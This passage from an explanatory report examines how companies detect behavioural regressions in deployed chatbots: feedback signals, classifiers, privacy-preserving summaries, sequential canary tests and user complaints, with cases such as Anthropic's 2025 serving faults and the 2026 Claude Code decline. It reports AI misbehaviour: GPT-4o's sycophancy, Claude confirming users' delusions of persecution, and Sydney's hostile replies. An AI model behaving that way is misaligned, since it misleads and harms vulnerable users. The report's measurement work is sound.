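Here $S_i$ is user $i$'s total use over the week, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 users send 2 messages each and another 50 send 20 each. Depth is 11 messages. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to 20, even though total use falls from 1,100 messages to 1,000. Breadth would show the loss, so it helps to read the two together.

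Han and colleagues count a new user as retained if the person is active between days 8 and 14 after first using the chatbot, so this measure of longer-term return takes at least two weeks. They found that a thumbs-up share 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of returning, and a thumbs-down share 10 points higher with 7% lower odds. The odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. At Google, the correlation between the tone of a developer's messages in one month and use of the assistant in the next was only 0.15. Satisfaction with replies is therefore only weakly related to return visits, and a fall in the return rate does not show what went wrong.

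The return rate also doesn't measure why people come back or don't. Someone who consults a chatbot every evening counts as a success even if they do it because they no longer trust their own judgment, and a user who solves a legal problem in one sitting and never needs help again counts as a loss.

Cancellations come only from paying users. A monthly subscriber who dislikes a new version has little reason to cancel before the next payment, so cancellations can lag the release by weeks. People also cancel because a project has ended or the price has gone up, so cancellations are an imperfect measure of quality even if, as OpenAI argues, people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long term. Given the protests over GPT-4o's removal, cancellations might even rise when a company withdraws a version that flattered people.

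### How a classifier turns text into a rate

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. For conversations, it is now usually a language model with written instructions. Sharma and colleagues began by defining levels of severity. For one type of problem, called reality distortion potential, "mild" covers a sycophantic reply or a failure to correct a small factual error, "moderate" covers validating a questionable belief, and "severe" covers confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. A small model first screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest against the definitions. Of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, it rated 0.076% as severe.

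Such a rate contains two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier flags, and a miss is a harmful one that it passes. If $\pi$ is the true share of harmful conversations, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

When a harm is rare, most of the conversations a classifier flags can be false positives. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 1.09% of all conversations, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. If a new version doubles the true rate of harm, the measured rate rises only to 1.18%, an increase of about 8%.

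An A/B test helps because the same errors affect both arms. As long as $s$ and $f$ are equal in the two,

$$r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} = (s-f)(\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}})$$

so the difference shrinks but keeps its direction. The condition can fail, though. If the new version writes more warmly, a classifier for flattery may flag more of its harmless replies, and $f$ is then higher in one arm.

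Error rates vary a great deal with the task. When Liu, Zhang and Choi used a small model to find feedback in full conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Sharma and colleagues report that their larger model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it accepts "severe" where a person chose "moderate". Their screening step also dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor, so the larger model never rated them.

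The human labels behind these figures are uncertain too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nam and colleagues' raters reached 0.72 on tone. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* cites a kappa of only 0.13 on interaction quality, from OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming's study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. People agree far more easily on whether a message sounds annoyed than on whether a conversation went well, so a classifier of conversation quality has no firm standard to match.

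Classifiers work on live traffic when people can define the behavior to be measured. In early A/B tests of GPT-5's main model, OpenAI measured sycophancy on a random sample of replies and found that it was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The two methods agree fairly well. But OpenAI gives the live result only as a relative change, so readers can't tell whether one reply in ten or one in a thousand was still sycophantic.

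OpenAI could make that comparison because it had decided what to count before the release. In April 2025, however, it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its A/B tests lacked a signal detailed enough to show the problem. Defining what to count, checking the classifier against human labels and measuring the old version all take time. A company that starts only after users complain has to do this work while the faulty version is running. It may also be tempted to choose whichever severity level makes the release look acceptable.

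A classifier can process old conversations later, but the comparison is then weaker. Sharma and colleagues applied theirs to a year of conversations on which users had left feedback. Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. They could not attribute the rise to the models because the mix of people leaving feedback may also have changed. Some definitions are not ready in time even when a company knows it needs them. OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and it deployed an update reflecting that work in October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

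### Human review and live test prompts

Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody had defined and judge how serious they are. In tests before GPT-5's release, the main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of sexual content, but OpenAI's researchers read the replies and judged the violations low in severity.

A team can read only a tiny share of the messages sent to a widely used model. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. A team that read 10,000 a day would see one in 250,000. To estimate a rate, the team also has to sample at random, because the conversations users report are not typical.

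Reviewers also miss things, particularly plausible factual errors. OpenAI compared human judges with an automatic fact-checker that could search the web, and their verdicts matched on 75% of claims. OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the fact-checker tended to find more real errors than the judges.

A company can also send fixed test prompts to the live service every few minutes and compare the answers with earlier ones. This requires no user data and can expose a serving fault within minutes. However, it doesn't cover real conversations, and it can miss a fault that affects only some servers. If each test prompt had an independent 16% chance of hitting the fault, as at the peak of Anthropic's routing error, ten in a row would all miss it about 17% of the time. Prompts sent in new sessions would never have caught the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left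 idle.

### Measuring use without reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so companies restrict who may read the conversations. Much of the later work on summarizing use without exposing individuals builds on Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes Clio's main stages. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A model then summarizes each remaining group, and another check scores the summary for privacy from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (general details only).

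Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to examine the conversations counted in their rates. According to the summary of one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, a pattern that a rate alone would not have revealed.

Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer an alternative from Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let $M$ be the procedure that produces the published summaries. For every set of possible results $E$,

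$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the summaries come out almost the same whether or not any one conversation is in the collection, so they can reveal very little about it. Urania adds random noise when it forms the groups and counts their members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then adds noise again and passes only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, to the program that writes the final summary.

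The stronger guarantee makes the summaries less detailed. If no keyword on the list fits a new kind of misbehavior, it cannot appear in the summary. Urania can build its list from the conversations themselves, but a word then has to occur in enough of them to pass a privacy threshold.

Discarding small groups causes a similar problem during a canary. Suppose a canary produces 100,000 conversations and 76 of them are severe, which matches the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for reality distortion. If those 76 split evenly between two themes, each group has 38 conversations, and a minimum group size of 50 removes both. The classifier would still count the cases, but the company would get no description of them.

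Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time. They could see a user express regret within a conversation, but could not follow that user afterward to learn whether the advice had done harm.

| Signal | Delay | Coverage | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and hearts | Moments | 0.6% of turns (Google, thumbs); 0.1% of messages (Meta, hearts) | Praise for granting a bad request counts as quality |
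| Side-by-side choice | Moments | Only where the product asks | A warm reply beats a more accurate one |
| Regenerated or edited reply | Seconds to minutes | Conversations in which the user tries again | Wanting a second draft counts as failure |
| Tone of the next message | Seconds to minutes | About 8% of turns (Google) | A pasted error message counts as anger |
| Conversation length | End of the conversation | All conversations | Struggle or reliance counts as interest |
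| Return rate | A day to a month | Nearly all users with accounts | Dependence counts as usefulness |
| Cancellations | Often weeks | Paying users only | A finished project counts as dissatisfaction |
| Automatic classifier | Hours to days, once it exists | Any sample the company can process | Harm outside the definition counts as normal |
| Human review | Days | A tiny sample | A plausible error counts as correct |
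| Live test prompts | Minutes | No real conversations | A good answer to a fresh prompt counts as a healthy service |

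## How quickly can a canary show that behavior has changed?

A canary starts producing numbers within minutes, but the first ones are weak evidence of a change. If the new version gives five bad replies in its first hour and the old version gives three, chance could easily explain the gap. Engineers want to stop a harmful release early, so they keep checking the figures as they arrive. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checking, so engineers who use them this way get far more false alarms than they expect.

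### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary test assumes that the company chooses a sample size beforehand, collects that much data and tests it once. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were really the same. Suppose the company raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at most $\alpha$, usually 5%. If $H_0$ is the hypothesis that the versions don't differ and $p_n$ is the p-value after $n$ observations, the test guarantees that

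$$\Pr_{H_0}[p_n \le \alpha] \le \alpha \quad \text{for a single } n \text{ chosen in advance}$$

Each additional check of a canary's metrics raises the risk of a false alarm. The risks don't simply add up, because each check includes the data from earlier ones, but they grow quickly. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's calculation for clinical trials, in which ten unadjusted checks raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. A significance threshold of 1.07% at each check brought the overall rate back to 5%, but only for those ten checks.

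A dashboard that updates every few seconds allows thousands of checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes engineers at Netflix repeatedly applying tests designed to be used once to their canaries, hoping to catch faults early. The paper reports a simulation of 100 canaries in which the two arms did not differ, with tests run after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false alarm is certain eventually if there is no upper limit on the number of checks.

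KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* that Meta's engineers stopped investigating alarms when most were false, which is the behavior Google warns of. Some of Meta's checks had thresholds so tight that ordinary fluctuation crossed them, and others ran on groups too small to give a stable reading. Meta took a year to cut the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

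### Tests that allow constant checking

A sequential test gives a stronger guarantee, which covers all the checks together:

$$\Pr_{H_0}[p_n \le \alpha \text{ for some } n \ge 1] \le \alpha$$

In words, if the new version is no different from the old one, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks. Engineers can therefore check after every reply and stop the release as soon as the p-value falls below the threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) proposed putting such p-values on ordinary A/B testing dashboards, so that people could keep checking results during a test, as they already did.

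One way to build a sequential test is to treat it as a series of bets. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use this approach to check whether a model's behavior has changed. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, observation by observation, that the versions differ. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if they don't. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets lucky. If $W_t$ is the gambler's wealth after $t$ rounds, then

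$$\Pr_{H_0}\Big[\sup_{t} W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big] \le \alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is 5%, the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20, so the test raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20.

Suppose the two arms are equally large and the company counts harmful replies. If the versions are the same, each harmful reply is equally likely to come from either arm. A gambler who suspects that the new version has doubled the rate expects two-thirds of the harmful replies to come from it. Each one from the new version multiplies the gambler's wealth by $\frac{2/3}{1/2} = \frac{4}{3}$, and each one from the old version multiplies it by $\frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$. These factors average 1, so the bet is fair under $H_0$. If the rate has doubled, the wealth reaches 20 after about 55 harmful replies on average.

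The two arms of a canary can be different sizes. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) simulates a canary with 80% of users in one arm and 20% in the other, and tests whether errors split in the same proportion. The test depends only on which arm each error came from, so it remains valid when the total number of errors rises and falls during the day.

### Failures that show within seconds

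Sequential tests at Netflix detected technical faults in two canaries in about a minute or less. In the first, a software bug stopped titles from playing on multiple devices. The app logs an event whenever a title starts, and the test compared the time between these events in the two arms. Titles started less often in the arm with the new version, and the p-value fell below 1% after 11.08 seconds. In the second canary, titles still played but took longer to begin, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. According to Lindon and colleagues, the company's existing fixed-sample tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

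Starts were only modestly slower, with the median wait growing by between 11 and 255 milliseconds (99% confidence). The test could detect this because it compared the whole distribution of waiting times in each arm, not just the averages. Netflix wanted to compare whole distributions because a few very long waits can drive away people with slow connections while barely changing the mean.

These events suit the method because people press play all day and the software logs each start automatically. Data accumulates within seconds, and nobody has to judge whether a title that won't play is a fault. Failed requests and slow replies at a busy chatbot have the same properties, so engineers should be able to detect them about as fast. Harmful advice is much rarer, and a person or a classifier has to recognize it. Even at Netflix, counts that arrive slowly, such as play starts on a rarely used device,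 take longer to test.

A canary also needs a rule for stopping when nothing is wrong, since a sequential test that only looks for faults could run forever on a good version. In Lindon and colleagues' method, developers choose a tolerance and stop the canary once they are confident that any difference is smaller than that. Their formula for a single check requires about 350,000 observations in each arm to rule out a gap of more than one percentage point anywhere in the distribution. A tolerance one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many.

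### The price of constant checking

A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check than an ordinary test does, because it has to account for all the other checks. In *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, Schultzberg (2026) calculates that with a common family of sequential tests, Spotify has to plan for two to three times the sample of an ordinary test to have the same chance of detecting a given effect. Large effects end the test long before it reaches that size, so the larger sample is needed mainly to detect small regressions.

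A company that needs only a few checks can use a test that requires less data. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) designed a test for Meta that checks results once a day from the fifth day and must reach a decision by a fixed deadline. On about 2,000 past experiments, it would have finished in 8 days on average, compared with the usual 14. They accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Because the test can't stop before the fifth day, it suits a long A/B test but not the first stage of a canary, when a serious fault should end the release within the hour.

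*Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (Ho and Thomas, 2026) describes a test at the software company Atlassian that can also stop early when a change looks useless. It reduced the sample size by a median of 45.5%, and more than three-quarters of its decisions were to stop for this reason. If a test reaches its maximum length without a result, Ho and Thomas accept $H_0$. In a test of whether a feature helps, this cautiously keeps the old version. But a canary's $H_0$ is that nothing has become worse, so the same default would release the new version to everyone.

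Some statisticians dispute that checking results constantly has to require more data. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows how to turn any fixed-sample test into a sequential one that gives the same result at the planned end. At each moment, the sequential test calculates the probability that the original test will find a difference, given the data so far and assuming that the versions don't differ. Stopping early may then depend on a random draw, which Ho and Thomas think decision makers may not accept. Data from before the change can also reduce the sample needed. Lindon, Ham and colleagues halved the average sample for one Netflix test by adjusting for each device's earlier performance. This probably helps less with rare harms, since most users' histories contain no cases of them.

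All these tests start counting at the release. If a fault appears three weeks later, as a serving fault can, three weeks of normal data will dilute its effect on the test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection for such faults. These methods are designed to detect a shift that happens at an unknown time, and setting them to raise fewer false alarms makes them slower to detect a real change.

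### A rare harmful reply

Behavioral regressions are harder to detect than failed playback. To calculate how much harder, suppose each arm gets 1 million conversations a day and the new version raises the rate of some harmful reply from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

If the company could recognize every such reply, it would count about 100 cases in the control arm and 200 in the canary on the first day. The difference, measured in standard errors, is

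$$z = \frac{200 - 100}{\sqrt{200 + 100}} \approx 5.8$$

A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million days, so a day is more than enough to detect the change. The gambler who needs about 55 cases would have them within four or five hours.

Real detection is imperfect. Suppose that a classifier catches every harmful reply but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On the first day it flags about 5,100 conversations in the control arm and 5,200 in the canary. The difference is still about 100, but random variation in that difference is now about 100 as well, so the regression is invisible. The number of conversations that each arm needs is

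$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of conversations flagged in the two arms. The figure 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects the regression four times out of five. With $p_1 = 0.00510$ and $p_2 = 0.00520$, $n$ is about 8.1 million, so the test takes about 8 days.

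Suppose the company has no classifier and relies on complaints. If 1% of harmed users report the reply and nobody files a false report, the control arm produces about one report a day and the canary about two. The same formula then gives a wait of about 24 days. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) presents a sequential test for data like this, such as calls to customer support. The test allows the rate to vary with the time of day but assumes that reports arrive independently, so one user who files five reports can distort the result.

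These times assume a single test at the end. A company that wants to check continuously may have to plan for a maximum duration two to three times as long, by Schultzberg's estimate. Schultzberg also warns that his formula overstates power when the event occurs in 1% of cases or fewer, which applies to every example here, so tests designed for counts are a better choice.

The 8-day estimate also depends on the classifier having the same error rates in both arms. A rise in wrong flags from 0.50% to 0.51% would look just like a doubling of the harm, however much data the company collected. A second check that removed nine-tenths of the wrong flags, without losing any real cases, would shorten the test from 8 days to about one.

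All three times are too short if some users account for many conversations, since one person's conversations tend to be alike from day to day. Perini and colleagues calculate how many independent days $t$ days of data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{t^2}{\sum_{i,j \le t} R_{ij}}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of days $i$ and $j$. If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.1, it would take 36 days to collect the equivalent of 8 independent days. Collecting the equivalent of 24 would be impossible, because the total can't exceed 10. Correlations usually fade as days get further apart, so the actual slowdown is likely to be smaller. Clustering slows even perfect detection, because several of one day's cases can come from the same person.

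Ho and Thomas avoid the correlation between days by counting each user only once, after a fixed period such as seven days. Users then enter the test in separate batches, but a seven-day period delays the first result by a week. Correcting an ordinary test for clusters doesn't make it safe to check repeatedly. In simulated surveys, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applied an ordinary test with this correction after every ten respondents. The test's false-alarm rate rose far above 5%, while the sequential version's rate stayed below 5%.

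Watching many behaviors takes longer than watching one. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless release has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the measures, testing each at the 0.25% level. In the classifier example, this would lengthen the test from 8 days to about 15.

A company can detect some of these changes much sooner with test prompts, because it can choose ones that often draw harmful replies. If the old version gave the harmful reply on 10% of the chosen prompts and the new one on 20%, about 200 prompts for each version would be enough to detect the change. Richter and colleagues found something similar when they retrained three small open models to remove their safety training. On prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, their sequential test detected most of the altered models within a few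 hundred to 2,000 samples, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

### Canary size and harm before detection

Google reasons that the damage from a bad release is proportional to the traffic exposed to it. This assumes that engineers take about as long to detect the fault in a small canary as in a full release. The assumption holds for a server that fails one request in five, but not for a harm so rare that a small canary takes much longer to produce enough cases to detect it.

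Let $N$ be the number of conversations the whole service handles each day, $s$ the share that goes to the canary, and $n$ the number that the canary needs for the test. Suppose the control arm is the same size. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the rate of harmful replies. Collecting the sample takes $n/(sN)$ days, and on each of those days the new version gives $\Delta s N$ harmful replies that the old one would not have given. The total is

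$$\Delta s N \times \frac{n}{sN} = \Delta n$$

The result doesn't depend on the canary's share. If a company makes its canary one-tenth the size, one-tenth as many people use the new version each day, but the test takes ten times as long.

| How the company finds cases | Conversations needed per arm | Time at 1 million a day | Time at 100,000 a day | Extra harmful replies before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
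| Perfect detection | 240,000 | 6 hours | 2.4 days | 24 |
| Classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% | 8.1 million | 8 days | 81 days | 800 |
| Reports from 1% of harmed users | 24 million | 24 days | 8 months | 2,400 |

Better detection reduces the harm in this table, while a smaller canary only spreads it over more time. Few companies would wait 81 days. If a canary with 100,000 conversations a day ended after a week, the classifier test would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the regression. The company would then most likely widen the release and expose all users to the regression.

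Some delays don't depend on the number of conversations. A user may take days to discover that advice was wrong, and support staff may take several more to pass the complaint on. If this takes $D$ days however large the canary is, the total number of extra harmful replies becomes

$$\Delta\,(n + sND)$$

A smaller canary does reduce the second term, the number of extra harmful replies caused by the delay. Suppose the company can recognize every harmful reply, but only after a week. With 1 million conversations a day in the canary, the new version gives about 24 extra harmful replies while the sample builds up and another 700 because of the delay. With 100,000 conversations a day, the figures are 24 and 70.

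A new version can also change how soon complaints arrive. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, study this problem for outcomes such as purchases, which one arm may produce sooner without producing more in the end. Similarly, a version whose mistakes take longer to discover will look better in the first week than it really is. Their method gives a valid range for the difference between the arms so far, however often anyone checks, but it doesn't predict later outcomes.

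The arithmetic supports Google's advice to look for clear faults, such as crashes, in the small first step and for less obvious ones as the rollout grows. Meta's engineers can switch off a check on the smallest canaries, where there is too little data for a meaningful result. A skipped check provides no evidence that the version is safe, so Meta has to run it at a later stage.

A larger control arm also shortens the test. A 5% canary needs only a little over half as many conversations if the company compares it with the other 95% of traffic instead of with an equally small control, according to Schultzberg's formula for unequal arms. In the classifier example, this cuts the test from 8 days to a little over 4 and the extra harmful replies from 800 to about 430. The larger control has almost no downside, because those users would have had the old version anyway.

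### When no cases appear

Often a team looks for a particular harm in a canary and finds none. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no cases in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A team that reads 10,000 random conversations without finding a case can conclude that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. In the example above, the harmful version's rate was 2 in 10,000, so this result would not rule it out. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would have to read 30,000 conversations and find nothing.

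Even a low upper limit on the rate can allow many cases in a large service. If 100,000 canary conversations contain no cases, the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 cases daily.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess treatments, advises them to also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. This matters even more when the evidence consists of complaints. Suppose 1 million canary conversations produce no reports of a harmful reply. By the rule, the rate of reports is at most 3 in a million, but if only 1% of harmed users report, the harm itself could be as common as 3 in 10,000. The company rarely knows what percentage of harmed users report. Drug regulators have the same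 problem, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

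## What do user complaints reveal, and why are they slow to interpret?

Few harmed users complain, but those who do can report a fault that nobody had thought to measure. A developer whose programming assistant keeps forgetting its plan can tell that something is wrong without a definition of the fault, which a classifier would need in its instructions. Users noticed two declines in the quality of Anthropic's products, in 2025 and 2026, that the company's own tests had missed, and both times Anthropic needed weeks to find all the causes.

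### The serving faults of August and September 2025

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing error began on August 5. It sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine load-balancing change made the error much more common, and two days later it peaked at 16% of requests.

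Two more faults had appeared by then, on August 25 and 26. Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never occur, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code. New code for choosing the next token exposed an old compiler flaw that could drop the most probable token from consideration. This flaw appeared or disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

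The routing error affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while on Google's cloud service the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Two developers using the same model through different services could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports of its quality.

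Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished task can still record a success. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, even a 20-point fall in the success rate of those requests would have lowered the overall rate by only 0.16 points.

Reading the conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to them, particularly when users have not submitted them as feedback. A report sent through the product gives engineers a conversation to examine, while a post on Reddit usually includes neither the full conversation nor a record of which servers handled it.

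Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers did not immediately see the link. By then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that the company was throttling the model or had secretly replaced it. Users were right that answers had become worse, but Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

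In a notice on September 9, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. It had rolled back the misconfiguration on September 2 and corrected the routing logic on September 4, but the routing fix did not reach every platform until September 18. It also withdrew the new token-selection code from Sonnet 4, though its engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on that model.

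### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 affected different people at different times:

| Change | In force | Who met it | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
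| Prompt limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code; a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

A developer who kept the default effort setting and often left sessions idle over lunch would have seen Claude Code get worse on March 4 and again on March 26, then improve on April 7 and April 10. After six days with none of the three problems, it would have gotten worse again on April 16. A second developer, who had chosen high effort and never paused for an hour, would have noticed nothing until April 16. When engineers pool reports from users like these, no single date stands out, and any one explanation fails to fit many of the complaints. The pooled reports look like ordinary week-to-week variation in user satisfaction.

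Some users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which seemed unrelated, but Anthropic believes the bug that discarded reasoning was the cause. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing text that the model has already processed. The bug kept altering that text, so the service had to process it again.

Two other experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested the public version still didn't see what users were describing. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

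Hidden reasoning complicated the users' own investigations too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had stopped studying code before changing it and started editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to an analysis of this kind on Hacker News that the program no longer showed reasoning by default, so saved transcripts lacked it, and that this had probably influenced the findings. According to InfoQ, the symptoms Laurenzo reported still match the three causes closely, though Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

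Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that executives at first publicly attributed the complaints to deliberate, announced changes meant to reduce waiting and token use. One of these changes, the lower default effort, was a cause, but it did not explain the forgetfulness. Some customers felt that the company was blaming them, and several said they had canceled. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but said that the faults had specific technical causes.

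Complaints also left the size of the decline unclear. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure comes from one evaluation of the length limit alone, so neither figure refutes the other. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That one-point difference between two models is not evidence that Claude Code had declined in March.

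### Who complains, and what they can know

Much of the protest in 2026 came from heavy users of Claude Code. They are well placed to notice a change because they work with the tool all day and can compare it with last week's version, and they may have kept records that prove the change. But they run longer sessions and more complicated setups than most users, so a fault that ruins their work may barely affect anyone else. People who run the assistant in automated pipelines may notice a problem late, because a poor result can pass through several more tasks before anyone looks at it.

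Users must recognize flattery before they can complain about it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined how users do this, drawing on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users noticed that replies opened with stock praise. Others tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were weak, putting the same question to Claude or Gemini, or rewording a question to see whether ChatGPT would change sides.

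A developer could turn several of these tricks into offline tests. But the tricks work only for users who already suspect something or know what the answer should be. One person in the study was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it. This user lost that confidence, and had a problem to report, only when others began to describe the flattery as deliberate.

The forum's members also disagreed about whether flattery was a fault. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about it and 9.96% positive ones. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation valued the encouragement. The estimates are rough because they come from counting words on a list, and they don't describe ChatGPT users in general because the researchers searched for posts related to sycophancy. Still, a company could not have told from such totals whether its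 users wanted the behavior removed.

Users' accounts of when and why a model changed are less reliable than their descriptions of what it did. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable, although the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users came out in April. Many believed the company had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it. Training on human ratings came up as a cause in only about 0.05% of the discussion.

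A company can also receive an accurate complaint and fail to pass it to anyone who understands it. On November 23, 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that its test chatbot, Sydney, had called them "irrelevant and doomed". The support agent seemed puzzled and asked whether the post was about Bing, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot to a wider group in February 2023, and similar hostile replies soon made headlines. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible, said nobody had complained during a year of testing, but later acknowledged the team had missed some cases.

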